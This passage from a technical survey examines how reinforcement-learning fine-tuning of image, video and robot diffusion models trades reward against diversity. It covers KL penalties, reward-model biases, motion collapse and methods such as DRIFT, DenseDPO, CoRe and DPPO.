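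β = ( r(a) − r(b) ) / log( p_ref(b) / p_ref(a) )

In the three-image example, C is as likely as B at β = 0.91 and as likely as A at β = 1.12, so the three images are almost equally likely at β = 1.

Reversing the direction of the KL penalty does not prevent the loss of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the usual contrast, in which one direction favors a single mode and the other covers all of them, holds only for models too simple to match their target. A flexible model can match a target with many modes in either direction. Reversing the penalty changes the formula for the optimum, but equally rewarded outputs still have the same relative probabilities as in the reference model.

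The paper's formulas are correct, but its title overstates what they show. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. When good outputs have equal rewards, they keep their relative frequencies, so the optimum can fail this test by not adding diversity, without any loss of variety among those outputs. Collapse in the ordinary sense requires a penalty that is weak compared with the reward differences among good outputs. In the conference version, the claim covers "common settings" such as weak regularization and equal rewards.

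An image model can lose diversity in practice even if every output keeps some probability, because someone generating four images will almost certainly not see an output whose probability is 10^−43. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum gives every output some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the optimum cannot collapse, but the proof does not rule out this practical loss of diversity.

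For image models, the kind of reward affects diversity as much as β does. The strong penalty in the *GARDO* counting experiment had β = 0.04. If this β works as it does in the formula, which is only roughly true for penalties on denoising steps, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 12 and a difference of 1 multiplies them by about 70 billion. A pass-or-fail reward then removes the failures without changing the proportions among correct images. A preference model gives almost every image a different score, so the optimal distribution also concentrates on a few of the good images.

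GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, changes the rewards so that all outputs above a threshold end up equally likely. In the three-image example with β = 0.25 and a threshold of 1, B and C would each get 49% and A about 2%. The average reward would be 1.47 instead of 1.94, because MARA ignores C's higher reward relative to B. The method worked on language and chemistry models, but it needs the reference model's log-probability for each output, which is slow to compute for a diffusion model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the output's probability under the current model, which is also slow to compute for a diffusion model.

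### Losses that the objective does not require

One of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments shows more collapse than their theory predicts. They trained a language model to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both answers equally. The exact optimum keeps the original ratio between the two answers. Yet in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which was more likely at the start, but sometimes 2. A run that ends with only 2s cannot have reached the optimum, since 1 should still be more common.

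A toy model shows how this can happen. Give each image its own adjustable score and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The gradient of the average reward with respect to an image's score is then

p · ( r − average reward )

Suppose a model generates two images with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Both have a reward of 1, and every other image has a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the gradients for the two images' scores are 0.2 and 0.05. The more common image's score rises four times as fast, and its lead grows even though the two images are equally good.

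Finite samples make the loss of diversity worse. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the KL penalty acts only on images that the current model generates. Once a kind of image stops appearing, no gradient brings it back. A kind of image with a probability of 1% is absent from 79% of groups of 24 images.

If noisy training causes some of the loss of diversity, generating more images per prompt should reduce that loss. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) tested this on four animal prompts with an aesthetic reward. Generating more images per prompt raised both reward and diversity, while PPO had the lowest diversity on every prompt. A pure trade-off between reward and diversity would not produce this pattern, but four prompts are a small test.

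### Rewards that favour one style

A reward model can also narrow the range of styles by scoring one style higher for every prompt. Chen, Hu and colleagues show an example in which HPS-v2.1 gives a high score to an oily, over-rendered image that a model generated from a prompt asking for minimalism. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) reports that reward models penalize images that follow prompts for unconventional aesthetics and score historically important artworks far below AI-generated images.

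Even an accurate reward model can reduce diversity. Suppose 60% of people prefer photographs to paintings for some prompt. The Bradley–Terry model represents this as a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference model produces both equally often, the exact optimum at β = 1 is 60% photographs, which matches people's tastes. At β = 0.1, it is 98% photographs, which no longer suits the 40% of people who prefer paintings.

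### When narrowing is right and when it removes people

Less diversity is sometimes an improvement. The prompt "the flag of Japan" has one correct design. If a model draws two acceptable pictures and two wrong flags, each of the four equally often, the entropy of its outputs is 1.39 nats. After training removes the wrong flags, the entropy falls to 0.69 nats, but the variety among correct pictures has not changed. All the measures described above could show this as a loss of diversity. A fairer test would compare only images that satisfy the prompt.

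That test is harder to apply when the prompt is ambiguous. For the prompt "Four roses", DPOK training replaced whiskey-related images with images of flowers. The new images matched the literal words, but not what someone who wanted the whiskey brand was asking for.

The prompt "a doctor" leaves gender, race and age open, so images of many different people satisfy it. Suppose the reference model shows men in 80% of its images and the reward model scores images of men 0.1 higher. At β = 0.05, a model that exactly optimizes the objective shows men in 97% of its images. Every image still satisfies the prompt, so checking images individually would not detect the loss of diversity.

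Reward models differ in how strongly they favor images of White people. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for starting noise that made a model draw, for example, an Asian woman from a prompt like "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise to raise a reward and used a classifier to check who appeared in the result. Of the images that initially showed a non-White person, 89% changed to a White person under HPS, 76% under ImageReward and 36% under CLIP. When they lowered the reward instead, the images mostly stayed non-White, so the change was not just a return to the people the model usually draws. In a separate test with prompts that specified gender, PickScore raised the rate of sexualized images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

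These experiments left the model's weights frozen and pushed each image towards a higher score. They show which way a reward shifts images, but not how far fine-tuning would shift a whole model. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared two video models before and after tuning with rewards that included HPS. They generated ten videos of "a person" doing each of 42 activities. With prompts that also named an ethnicity, the share of male characters rose from 74% to 76% in one model and from 88% to 92% in the other.

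The ethnic mix changed little, partly because the original models already showed very little variety. In the second model, the White share was 89% both before and after tuning when the published scores are converted back to percentages, although Cai and colleagues report that tuning reduced the overrepresentation of White people. Their score subtracts an equal share from each group's actual share, and the published values add up to zero only if that equal share was one fifth before tuning and one quarter afterwards. Black people appeared in about four of the 420 videos before tuning and in none afterwards. In the first model, the White share rose from 97% to 98%.

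Some of the bias comes from human judgements. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces. They were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Between two real photographs, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked to rank by aesthetic preference.

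Mannering and colleagues then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. Of these, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 (0.49 to 0.68). It was not the strongest correlate of ImageReward's scores, possibly because ImageReward's raters were told to give more weight to fidelity and matching the prompt. Generating images to suit these preference models made faces younger and more feminine, and sometimes overrode a prompt that asked for an unattractive face.

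### Trading reward for diversity after training

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to manage this trade-off. They proved that maximizing reward without a penalty leads to a single image, and called this the inevitability of reward hacking. A KL penalty helped, but its best strength differed between models. SDXL produced good images with a penalty weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at the same weight. Each setting took 32 GPU-hours to test.

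Jena and colleagues argue that a penalty equally strong at every denoising step restricts the details more than diversity requires, because the early steps largely settle which kind of image appears. Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance, starts generation with the original model's predictions and gradually switches to those of a model tuned with DRaFT. The user can choose how quickly to switch without retraining. In a user study, the method improved both diversity and quality compared with DRaFT alone. However, the user has to keep both models, and the tuned model's own outputs are no more diverse than before.

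They also proposed Spectral Distance, a measure that compares how widely two sets of images spread and ignores any shift between them. This avoids a problem with recall, which tends to register a harmless change of style as lost diversity.

### DRIFT

DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, tries to preserve diversity during training. It makes three changes to GRPO:

- It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of visually similar ones. This leaves out images with extreme rewards, which could dominate the update.
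- It adds noise to the prompt's embedding, mostly in the early denoising steps, so the model sees slightly different versions of each prompt.
- It gives each image a bonus for its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group.

The bonus follows a technique called potential-based reward shaping. If d(x_t) is the diversity of a state, the bonus for each denoising step is d(x_next) − d(x_t), leaving out a discount factor. For example, if d rises from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.5, the bonuses are 0.2 and 0.3. In the classical theorem, d is zero once the process ends, so a last bonus of −0.5 cancels the first two. The total depends only on the starting state, which no later decision can change, so the bonus does not affect which policy is best.

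Liu, Li and colleagues apply this theorem to DRIFT, but their bonus does not meet the theorem's condition. They set the diversity of the starting noise to zero and keep that of the finished image, so the total in this example is 0.5. Because an unusual image gets a larger total bonus than a typical one, DRIFT optimizes a mixture of reward and diversity, and its optimum can differ from the original. This may be why the bonus helps. If the original optimum has little diversity, a bonus that left it unchanged could not make the final model more diverse.

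Models can also exploit the bonus. If 23 of the 24 images in a group are identical and the other is noise at a squared distance of 1 from them, the noise gets a bonus of 1 and the others get 0.04 each. DRIFT therefore caps the bonus, but if the cap is too low, most images earn the same bonus and diversity falls quickly. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) identifies the same weakness in any sum of reward and diversity, since enough diversity can make up for a low reward. It instead requires every image to reach a minimum reward.

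The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward. For the trained models, the diversity columns compare methods at the same reward, and the reward column compares them at the same diversity. CADS involves no training and adds noise to the prompt during generation.

| Method | DreamSim distance | CLIP distance | Recall | Vendi score | Reward (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
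| Original model | 0.65 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 72.7 | 0.17 |
| CADS | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 75.7 | 0.16 |
| GRPO | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 36.2 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 39.1 | 0.74 |
| GARDO | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 43.1 | 0.85 |
| DRIFT | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 44.0 | 0.91 |

The CADS row shows why one measure is not enough. Its images were more varied than the original model's on three measures, but its recall was only 0.70 because they also differed from the original model's images. The Vendi scores reach 76, which is higher than 40 images per prompt would allow, so they must combine images from several prompts and mix diversity within prompts with diversity across them.

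Liu, Li and colleagues report that DRIFT improved diversity by 4% to 81% over other reinforcement-learning methods, depending on the measure, model and reward. The 81% gain was in recall, which rose from very low values to only 0.17. DreamSim distance, another of the measures, is also used in DRIFT's training, so CLIP distance is a fairer test. By CLIP distance, DRIFT kept 58% of the original diversity, compared with 46% for GRPO and 55% for GARDO. DRIFT also generates extra images during training, which increased training time by 28% on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

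The KL penalty preserved little diversity in this comparison, but in the Flow-GRPO experiment, which used the same model and reward, it kept the model from generating near-identical images. A difference in the strength of the penalty could explain the different results.

### Correcting the reward's bias

DRIFT leaves the preference model's taste in style unchanged. Chen, Hu and colleagues' method, D²-Align, tries to correct it. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered HPS-v2.1's score for a glossy image, bringing it closer to human judgement. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learn a vector b that shifts the prompt's embedding e inside the reward model. The corrected reward uses the embedding

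e₋ + ω · ( e₊ − e₋ )

where e₊ and e₋ are normalized versions of e + b and e − b, and ω is greater than 1. Training first adjusts b to maximize the corrected reward on images from the frozen generator. It then fixes b and fine-tunes the generator on that reward.

In the reward model's representation, the first stage moves prompts closer to the look of the original model's images. The correction may therefore work partly by keeping the generator close to its starting point. Chen, Hu and colleagues report better quality and diversity than existing methods, including in human evaluations. But a single vector applies the same correction to every prompt, so it cannot remove a bias that appears only for some prompts, such as a preference for male faces in certain occupations.

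## Video models: rewards that favour stillness

The frames of a video have to be consistent with one another. A dog's markings should stay the same, and its legs should move smoothly. Many video rewards therefore include a measure of temporal consistency, such as the similarity between adjacent frames. But a clip that repeats a single frame is perfectly consistent, so a model can raise this part of its reward by reducing movement, a failure known as motion collapse.

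As with the biases of image rewards, a small difference in score can make a model produce far more nearly still clips. If 20% of a reference model's clips are nearly still and score 0.1 higher than the rest, the exact optimum at β = 0.05 raises their share to 65%.

Many automatic measures do not detect a loss of motion. VBench, a widely used benchmark, scores subject consistency, background consistency and motion smoothness, and clips with little movement do well on all three. VBench measures movement separately as dynamic degree, the percentage of clips that contain substantial motion.

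Generating video also takes a lot of compute. An 81-frame clip at 832 by 480 pixels contains about 97 million colour values, 123 times as many as a 512 by 512 image. Xue and colleagues used 64 GPUs to train a text-to-video model with DanceGRPO and 8 to train Stable Diffusion, even though they reduced the training clips to 480 by 480 pixels.

### VideoAlign

Early video preference data came from models that made short, low-resolution clips. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected new data for their VideoAlign project. They generated 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts with 12 text-to-video models, and professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs. The annotators separately judged visual quality, motion quality and match to the text, and could declare a tie.

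The project's reward model, VideoReward, gives each clip one score for each of these qualities. It uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / ( exp(r_A) + θ · exp(r_B) ), with θ = 5

Two clips with equal scores tie 67% of the time. When the scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring clip wins 60% of comparisons, ties 38% and loses 3%. When Liu and colleagues trained the ordinary model on the same data, it gave many tied pairs clearly different scores.

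VideoReward processes the video first and computes the visual and motion scores before it gets to the prompt. A clip therefore gets the same visual score whatever the prompt, and its motion score cannot reflect whether the prompt asked for movement. On a new benchmark of 26,500 pairs, VideoReward matched annotators' overall preferences 74% of the time, excluding ties. An older model, VideoScore, matched them 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

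Liu and colleagues then labelled pairs for Flow-DPO using the average of the three scores. They compared the strength β(1 − t)², which follows from Diffusion-DPO, with a constant β. The first three columns show how often VideoReward scored the tuned model's clip above the original's.

| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to text | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.2 |
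| Supervised fine-tuning on winners | 61% | 76% | 46% | 82.3 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 59% | 70% | 48% | 82.3 |
| Flow-DPO, β(1 − t)² | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.9 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.4 |

Training with the time-dependent β raised the model's visual and motion scores but lowered its text score. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues used only the gradients of the visual and motion scores to steer the original model during generation. The win rates were 86% for visual quality, 93% for motion and 27% for text. These were almost the same as with the time-dependent β, so that version of Flow-DPO behaved much as if the reward had no text score.

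Liu and colleagues explain this by treating β as the strength of the KL penalty. At t = 0.9, β(1 − t)² is only 1% of its value at t = 0, so little prevents the model from overfitting in the noisiest states. But β also multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, so early in training the model learns very little from these states. This weak signal may explain the poor match to the text, since the noisiest steps largely determine what a video contains. When Liu and colleagues trained for text match alone, the time-dependent version won 56% of comparisons and the constant version won 65%.

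VideoReward both labelled the training pairs and scored these results, so the win rates partly measure how well each method learned VideoReward's scores. Human raters also preferred the constant-β model to the original. But training for too long damaged the videos, and Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward's scores can stay high while people see quality fall.

### DanceGRPO on video

Xue and colleagues used VideoReward's visual and motion scores to train HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model. The visual score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion score from 1.37 to 3.85, which they report as gains of 56% and 181%. These percentages mean little, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. If every motion score were 10 points higher, the rankings would stay the same but the motion gain would be 22%.

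They also trained SkyReels-I2V, which animates a given image. They optimized only its motion score because the input image largely determines how the video looks and how well it matches the text. They report a 91% gain in that score. They left out VideoReward's text score because it was unstable. Human artists preferred the tuned versions of both models in tests with 200 prompts per model.

The published scores for these models include no separate measure of how much the clips move. This omission matters because, in later tests, VideoReward's motion score often rose when movement was removed.

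### Labels that favour clean, slow clips

The bias can enter before any reward model exists. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) reports that current video models make clean slow-motion clips but often produce distorted limbs or flicker when a scene moves quickly. Annotators who compare two independently generated clips therefore tend to choose the slower one. DPO then trains the model to reduce movement, even if the annotators were only trying to avoid the distortions.

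Wu and colleagues remove this difference by making both clips from the same real video. They add noise to the video twice, with a different noise sample each time:

x_η = (1 − η) · x_real + η · ε, with η between 0.65 and 0.8

The model then denoises both versions. The early denoising steps determine most of the large-scale movement, so starting partway through gives two clips with similar movement but different details. Annotators can judge the details without also choosing between more and less movement.

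Because the two clips are aligned in time, annotators can also compare them one second at a time. In over 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one segment. If clip A has better hands for three seconds and clip B for the next two, a single label for the whole pair would also teach the model to imitate A's flawed ending. DenseDPO avoids this by adding up the evidence from each segment inside the loss:

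−log sigmoid( −β · Σ_f l_f · ( Δ_f(A) − Δ_f(B) ) )

Here Δ_f is the change in denoising error on segment f relative to the reference model, and l_f is 1 if A wins the segment and −1 if B wins. Segments without a clear winner do not contribute.

The table shows results on MotionBench, a set of 419 prompts that describe dynamic human actions. The last three columns are scores from VisionReward, a model of human judgements about video.

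| Method | Dynamic degree | Visual quality | Match to text | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.7 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.154 |
| DPO on independent clips | 72.6 | 0.172 | 0.355 | 0.239 |
| DPO on motion-matched clips | 80.0 | 0.152 | 0.347 | 0.229 |
| DenseDPO | 84.7 | 0.179 | 0.359 | 0.232 |

Ordinary DPO improved every score except movement. Pairing clips with similar amounts of movement restored most of the lost movement but lowered the other scores slightly, probably because the paired clips were less varied. Segment labels recovered the remaining losses with 10,000 labelled pairs instead of 30,000, although labelling took about as long. The advantage disappeared when Wu and colleagues combined the segment labels into one verdict per pair, so it came from the finer labels and not from more careful annotators.

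Shorter segments also make automatic labelling more accurate. OpenAI's o3 model matched human preferences on 53% of five-second pairs when given the whole clips, and on 71% when it labelled each second separately and the labels were combined by majority vote.

*RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses real videos of everyday actions as winners and the model's own clips as losers, which avoids having to choose between two flawed clips. In a user study, people ranked the outputs of several versions of CogVideoX-5B, a text-to-video model. For motion quality, RealDPO's win rate was 71%, compared with 66% for the original model. The version tuned with VideoAlign, a learned video reward, had a win rate of 57%, so optimizing that reward had apparently made the movement look worse to people.

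### The motion ladder

In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested rewards by removing movement from clips. They took 120 edited videos from eight editing models and made three altered versions of each, all the same length. "Hold-2" keeps every second frame and shows it twice, "hold-4" keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and the frozen version repeats the first frame throughout.

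A composite reward scored these clips on how well the edit followed the instruction, how well it preserved the source and how consistent the frames were. An altered clip ranked first in 97% of cases. With four candidates, random ranking would put an altered clip first 75% of the time, so comparisons between two clips show the bias more clearly.

| Reward | Original scored above hold-2 | Original scored above frozen | An altered clip ranked first |
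|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Composite | 6% | 1% | 97% |
| VideoScore | 58% | 50% | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | 35% | 43% | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion score | 11% | 7% | 98% |

VideoScore barely distinguished the versions, while the composite and VideoReward's motion score strongly favoured less movement. Removing the consistency term from the composite reduced the share of altered clips in first place from 97% to 62%, so that term was the main cause. On a scale from 1 to 7, Claude Opus 4.8 gave similar clips an average of 3.7 when frozen, compared with 5.3 for the originals and 5.4 for hold-2.

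The rewards did not match human preferences. In a study with 25 raters, the original won 96% of votes against hold-2 and 98% against hold-4. This is compatible with the bias that Wu and colleagues describe, because a slow clip from a video model often has fewer distortions, whereas holding frames removes movement without making any frame cleaner.

The raters saw Hold-2, which follows the same path as the original with half as many distinct frames, so it stutters. They did not see frozen clips or smooth slow motion, so their votes don't establish a general preference for movement. Li, Gao and colleagues made a smoothly slowed version to test rewards, and the composite scored it above the original 66% of the time, but there are no human votes on it.

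### From a biased score to a still model

A biased score causes harm only if training exploits the bias. Li, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned UniVideo, a video editing model, on the composite using the one-step version of DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward through only the last denoising step. Movement fell by 28% across all clips and by 61% across those that had real movement to begin with, while the match to the text improved. The 61% figure appears to rest on only six clips, because the paper reports a p-value of 0.016 for a consistent result on all of them, which matches (1/2)^6.

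Choosing the best of several ordinary outputs did not noticeably reduce movement. Picking the best of 16 clips can make any kind of clip at most 16 times as common, a limit that fine-tuning does not have. Frozen clips that made up 0.01% of outputs would therefore remain below 0.2% after selection.

The results differed on a second model, CogVideoX-2b. Averaged over eight source videos, training on the composite raised movement by 19%, while training on VideoScore lowered it by 42% and training on a measure of frame-to-frame error lowered it by 88%. The composite's bias on the motion ladder therefore did not predict its effect on every model. Movement may have risen because it improved the other parts of the composite on CogVideoX-2b, but the paper does not test this. The problem also occurs outside small experiments. Li, Gao and colleagues note that the developers of LongCat-Video saw a reward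 produce static clips and responded by combining several rewards.

Li, Gao and colleagues address the problem by giving the reward model the differences between consecutive frames as an extra input. Their original reward model had little access to this information. A simple classifier trained on its internal features identified frozen clips with 96% accuracy but hold-2 clips with only 53%. The new model learns to score original clips above the held and frozen versions.

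Training on those pairs alone could teach the reward model to favour any kind of movement. The training data therefore also includes clips with fake movement, in which each frame is shifted and rotated at random. Without these examples, the reward model scored the original clip above the jittering one only 53% of the time. A third part of the training keeps the reward model's scores close to the original model's quality scores.

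The finished reward model ranked the original first in every motion-ladder test, as expected from its training, and also recognized 91% to 100% of clips altered in three new ways. Fine-tuning on it changed movement by 1% in UniVideo's moving clips and by 9% in CogVideoX-2b. Across the unaltered edits, human quality ratings barely correlated with the amount of movement (−0.09) but clearly correlated with how well the movement matched the source video (0.40). A good editing reward should therefore check how well the movement matches the source rather than how much movement there is.

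### Updating the reward during training

Some reward models score a video's noisy latent directly, which saves the compute needed to decode it into pixels. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the text-to-video model Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B on a fixed reward of this kind, and also trained it on real videos with the ordinary denoising loss to keep it stable.

| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
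|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 28 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The drop in dynamic degree means that the number of moving clips fell from 49 to 20 out of 72. Subject consistency rose, as expected when clips stop moving. In another table in the paper, dynamic degree is almost unchanged at 67 at step 500, but imaging quality is down to 60. The fixed reward made the videos worse in both sets of results, but not always by removing movement.

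Su and colleagues attribute the failure to drift, in which the generator moves to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. The generator's outputs did become more like one another and easier to tell apart from real videos. But the reward model already scored generated latents above real ones before this training began, with average scores of 0.67 and 0.55, so drift may have worsened an existing error.

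Their method, CoRe, keeps training the reward model on the generator's latest outputs. Each round uses a generated clip x_g, a preferred real video x_w and a less preferred real video x_l. If s is the reward model's raw score, its loss is

log( 1 + exp( s(x_g) − s(x_w) ) ) + ½ · log( 1 + exp( s(x_l) − s(x_w) ) )

Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses. The first teaches the reward model to score the preferred real video above the generated one. On its own, that could produce a detector of generated video that relies on invisible artifacts. The second term compares two real videos, so the model also has to learn something about quality. After ten such updates, the generator takes one step to reduce

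max( 0, s(x_w) − s(x_g) )

plus the denoising loss on real videos and a term that pulls the generated clip's internal features towards those of the real video for the same prompt.

Updating the reward model is not enough by itself to preserve motion. An earlier version of CoRe trained the generator to reach a fixed score of 0.9, and dynamic degree rose from 68 to 90 by step 300, then fell to 19 by step 750. The reward model gave both real and generated clips scores of about 0.55, so generated clips never reached the target and the loss kept changing the generator. CoRe now uses the real clip's score as the target, and its loss stops changing the generator once the generated clip scores as high, which happened in 44% of steps. Starting from the same checkpoint, 100 steps with the fixed target lowered dynamic degree to 57, while the relative target kept it at 69.

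Adding the feature term raised dynamic degree to between 82 and 85, apparently because the generator copied movement from the real videos. In the paper's main comparison, CoRe has a dynamic degree of 87 and averages 84.1 across six VBench measures, compared with an average of 81.4 for the original model. However, the averages for the two full-method runs in the detailed results work out at 81.0 and 81.4. The evidence that CoRe prevents motion collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves overall quality.

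### Two failures of group-relative training

GRPO learns from differences in reward between clips generated from the same prompt. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways those differences can mislead training.

Adding several reward scores together lets a model improve one while worsening another. Flicker or camera shake can raise a motion score but make the picture worse, and a stronger focus on matching the text prompt can reduce movement. Training Wan2.1 with DanceGRPO on all three VideoReward scores raised the text score from −1.91 to −1.17 and the motion score from 0.291 to 0.302, but lowered the visual score from 3.45 to 3.41.

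The second failure is saturation. As training proceeds, the clips in a group receive increasingly similar scores. GRPO's normalization then magnifies noise, as it does for images, and the reward can fluctuate or collapse.

The TaRoS method changes the weight of each score for every group of clips, giving a score more weight if its group average is high and if it separates the clips well. The measure of separation is 0 when all clips have the same score and 1 when only one clip has a score above zero. For four clips with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the measure is 0.69.

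With the same three scores, TaRoS raised the visual score to 3.50, the motion score to 0.309 and the text score to −0.71. In a study, 65 raters preferred TaRoS's motion in 48% of responses and the original model's in 19%. The study did not compare TaRoS with DanceGRPO.

The weighting rule only partly addresses saturation. A score that has saturated at a high level still gets extra weight for its high average. If all the scores saturate together, changing their weights does not help, because TaRoS still divides the combined reward by its standard deviation.

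### Is a static clip always a failure?

A user who enters the prompt "a still lake at dawn" may want a clip with almost no movement. If motion collapse is defined as any loss of movement, that clip would wrongly count as a failure. Dynamic degree has the same problem, since a model could score higher by adding waves to the lake.

Lost movement is best treated as a failure when the prompt or source video calls for that movement. In video editing, the source usually settles this. If an edit changes the colour of a walking person's jacket, the person should keep walking. Text prompts are less specific about movement. "A galloping horse" requires it, "a still lake at dawn" mostly rules it out, and "a street in Paris" allows either. If training removed every moving version of the Paris street, each remaining clip would still be acceptable, but the model would have lost diversity.

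An average over all prompts can hide these differences. Suppose that before training, a model produces moving clips for 90% of action prompts and 10% of still-scene prompts. If training lowers these rates to 30% and 0%, the average falls from 50% to 15%, but only the drop on action prompts is clearly a failure. Another model might reach 100% and 60%, which raises the average to 80% but makes most still scenes move.

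VideoReward's motion score cannot make this distinction because it does not depend on the prompt. Its text score can make the distinction. On the motion ladder, the text score fell from −0.17 for the original clips to −0.76 for the frozen ones, while the motion score rose. Wu and colleagues avoided most of the ambiguity by testing DenseDPO on prompts that describe dynamic actions, for which a still clip is almost always wrong.

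## Robot policies fine-tuned on task reward

A diffusion policy is a diffusion model that controls a robot. It takes the current observation, such as camera images and joint positions, and generates an action chunk, which is a short sequence of motor commands. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the policy then generates the next one from a new observation. Engineers usually train the policy to imitate human demonstrations.

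Demonstrators often solve the same task in different ways. If half steer left around a box and half steer right, a network trained to output the average action steers into the box. A diffusion model can represent both routes, and the starting noise determines which one the robot takes.

Unlike an image model, a robot policy affects its own next input. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how slight differences in noise can build up over successive action chunks, so that one attempt succeeds and another fails from the same starting scene. The reward usually records whether the robot completed the task, which is less subjective than image quality. Because this reward depends on what happens in the physical world or a simulator, training usually cannot backpropagate through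 it.

### Denoising inside the robot's own decisions

DDPO treats the denoising of an image as a single sequence of decisions. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* introduced DPPO, which places such a sequence inside each of the robot's decisions. If a task takes 50 action chunks and the sampler uses 10 denoising steps per chunk, the combined process has 500 decisions. The first ten produce a chunk, the robot executes it, the scene changes, and the sampler draws new noise for the next ten. PPO can train the whole process, as in DDPO.

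A reward can arrive only when the robot acts. DPPO therefore computes the advantage from the robot's decisions and passes it down to the denoising steps:

γ^k · ( R_h − V(c_h) )

Here R_h is the total reward from chunk h to the end of the attempt, with later rewards discounted, and V(c_h) is a value network's estimate of that total from the observation c_h. k is the number of denoising steps remaining. At γ = 0.9, for example, the first of ten steps would get 39% of the weight of the last. The value network takes only the observation as input. Training was less efficient and less stable when the network also had to estimate the value of partly denoised actions.

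DPPO can tune only the later denoising steps, using a frozen copy of the policy for the early steps and a trained copy for the rest. For policies that received object positions directly, DPPO pretrained with 20 steps and tuned the last 10, which saved time and memory without lowering final performance. For policies that used camera images, it replaced a 100-step sampler with a 5-step one and tuned all five steps. It also set a minimum noise level, because the standard schedule ends with almost no noise and the robot would explore too little.

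On Transport, a difficult simulated task for two robot arms, DPPO succeeded in over 90% of attempts. The developers also trained a policy to assemble furniture, first on 50 demonstrations and then with DPPO in simulation. On a real arm, without further training, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. A conventional policy that draws each action from a single Gaussian reached 88% in simulation but failed every trial on the real arm, apparently because its movements were jittery. Keeping that policy close to the demonstrations raised its success rate on the real arm to 50%.

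The paper's explanation is that each denoising step adds noise and then pulls the action back towards the demonstrated ones, so the robot's exploration stays close to movements a person might make. A KL penalty is meant to give similar protection against drifting into actions the training data doesn't cover. Staying close to the demonstrations helps less when the best solution lies far from them, which may be why DPPO did slightly worse than the Gaussian policy on one lamp-assembly task.

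These results date from 2024. Several later methods avoid computing the probability of each denoising step.

### A ratio built from denoising losses

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are robot policies that also take a written instruction, which lets one model perform many tasks. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a VLA model that generates its actions with flow matching. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) improved π0 with Flow Policy Optimization (FPO), a version of PPO that needs no probabilities. FPO keeps π0 frozen and trains a separate flow model, the actor, whose outputs π0 decodes into movements.

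FPO replaces PPO's probability ratio with one based on the actor's denoising loss. It measures how much the loss on each output has fallen since the actor generated that output, then standardizes these reductions across a batch to get z. The new ratio is exp(βz), where β sets how sensitive it is to z. FPO then clips this ratio as PPO does.

Because of the standardization, clipping limits differences within the batch but not how far the policy moves overall. Suppose the losses on two outputs have fallen by 0.001 and 0.003. The standardized reductions are −1 and 1, which at β = 0.1 give ratios of 0.90 and 1.11, although both outputs have probably become more likely. Reductions of 0.1 and 0.3 would give the same ratios.

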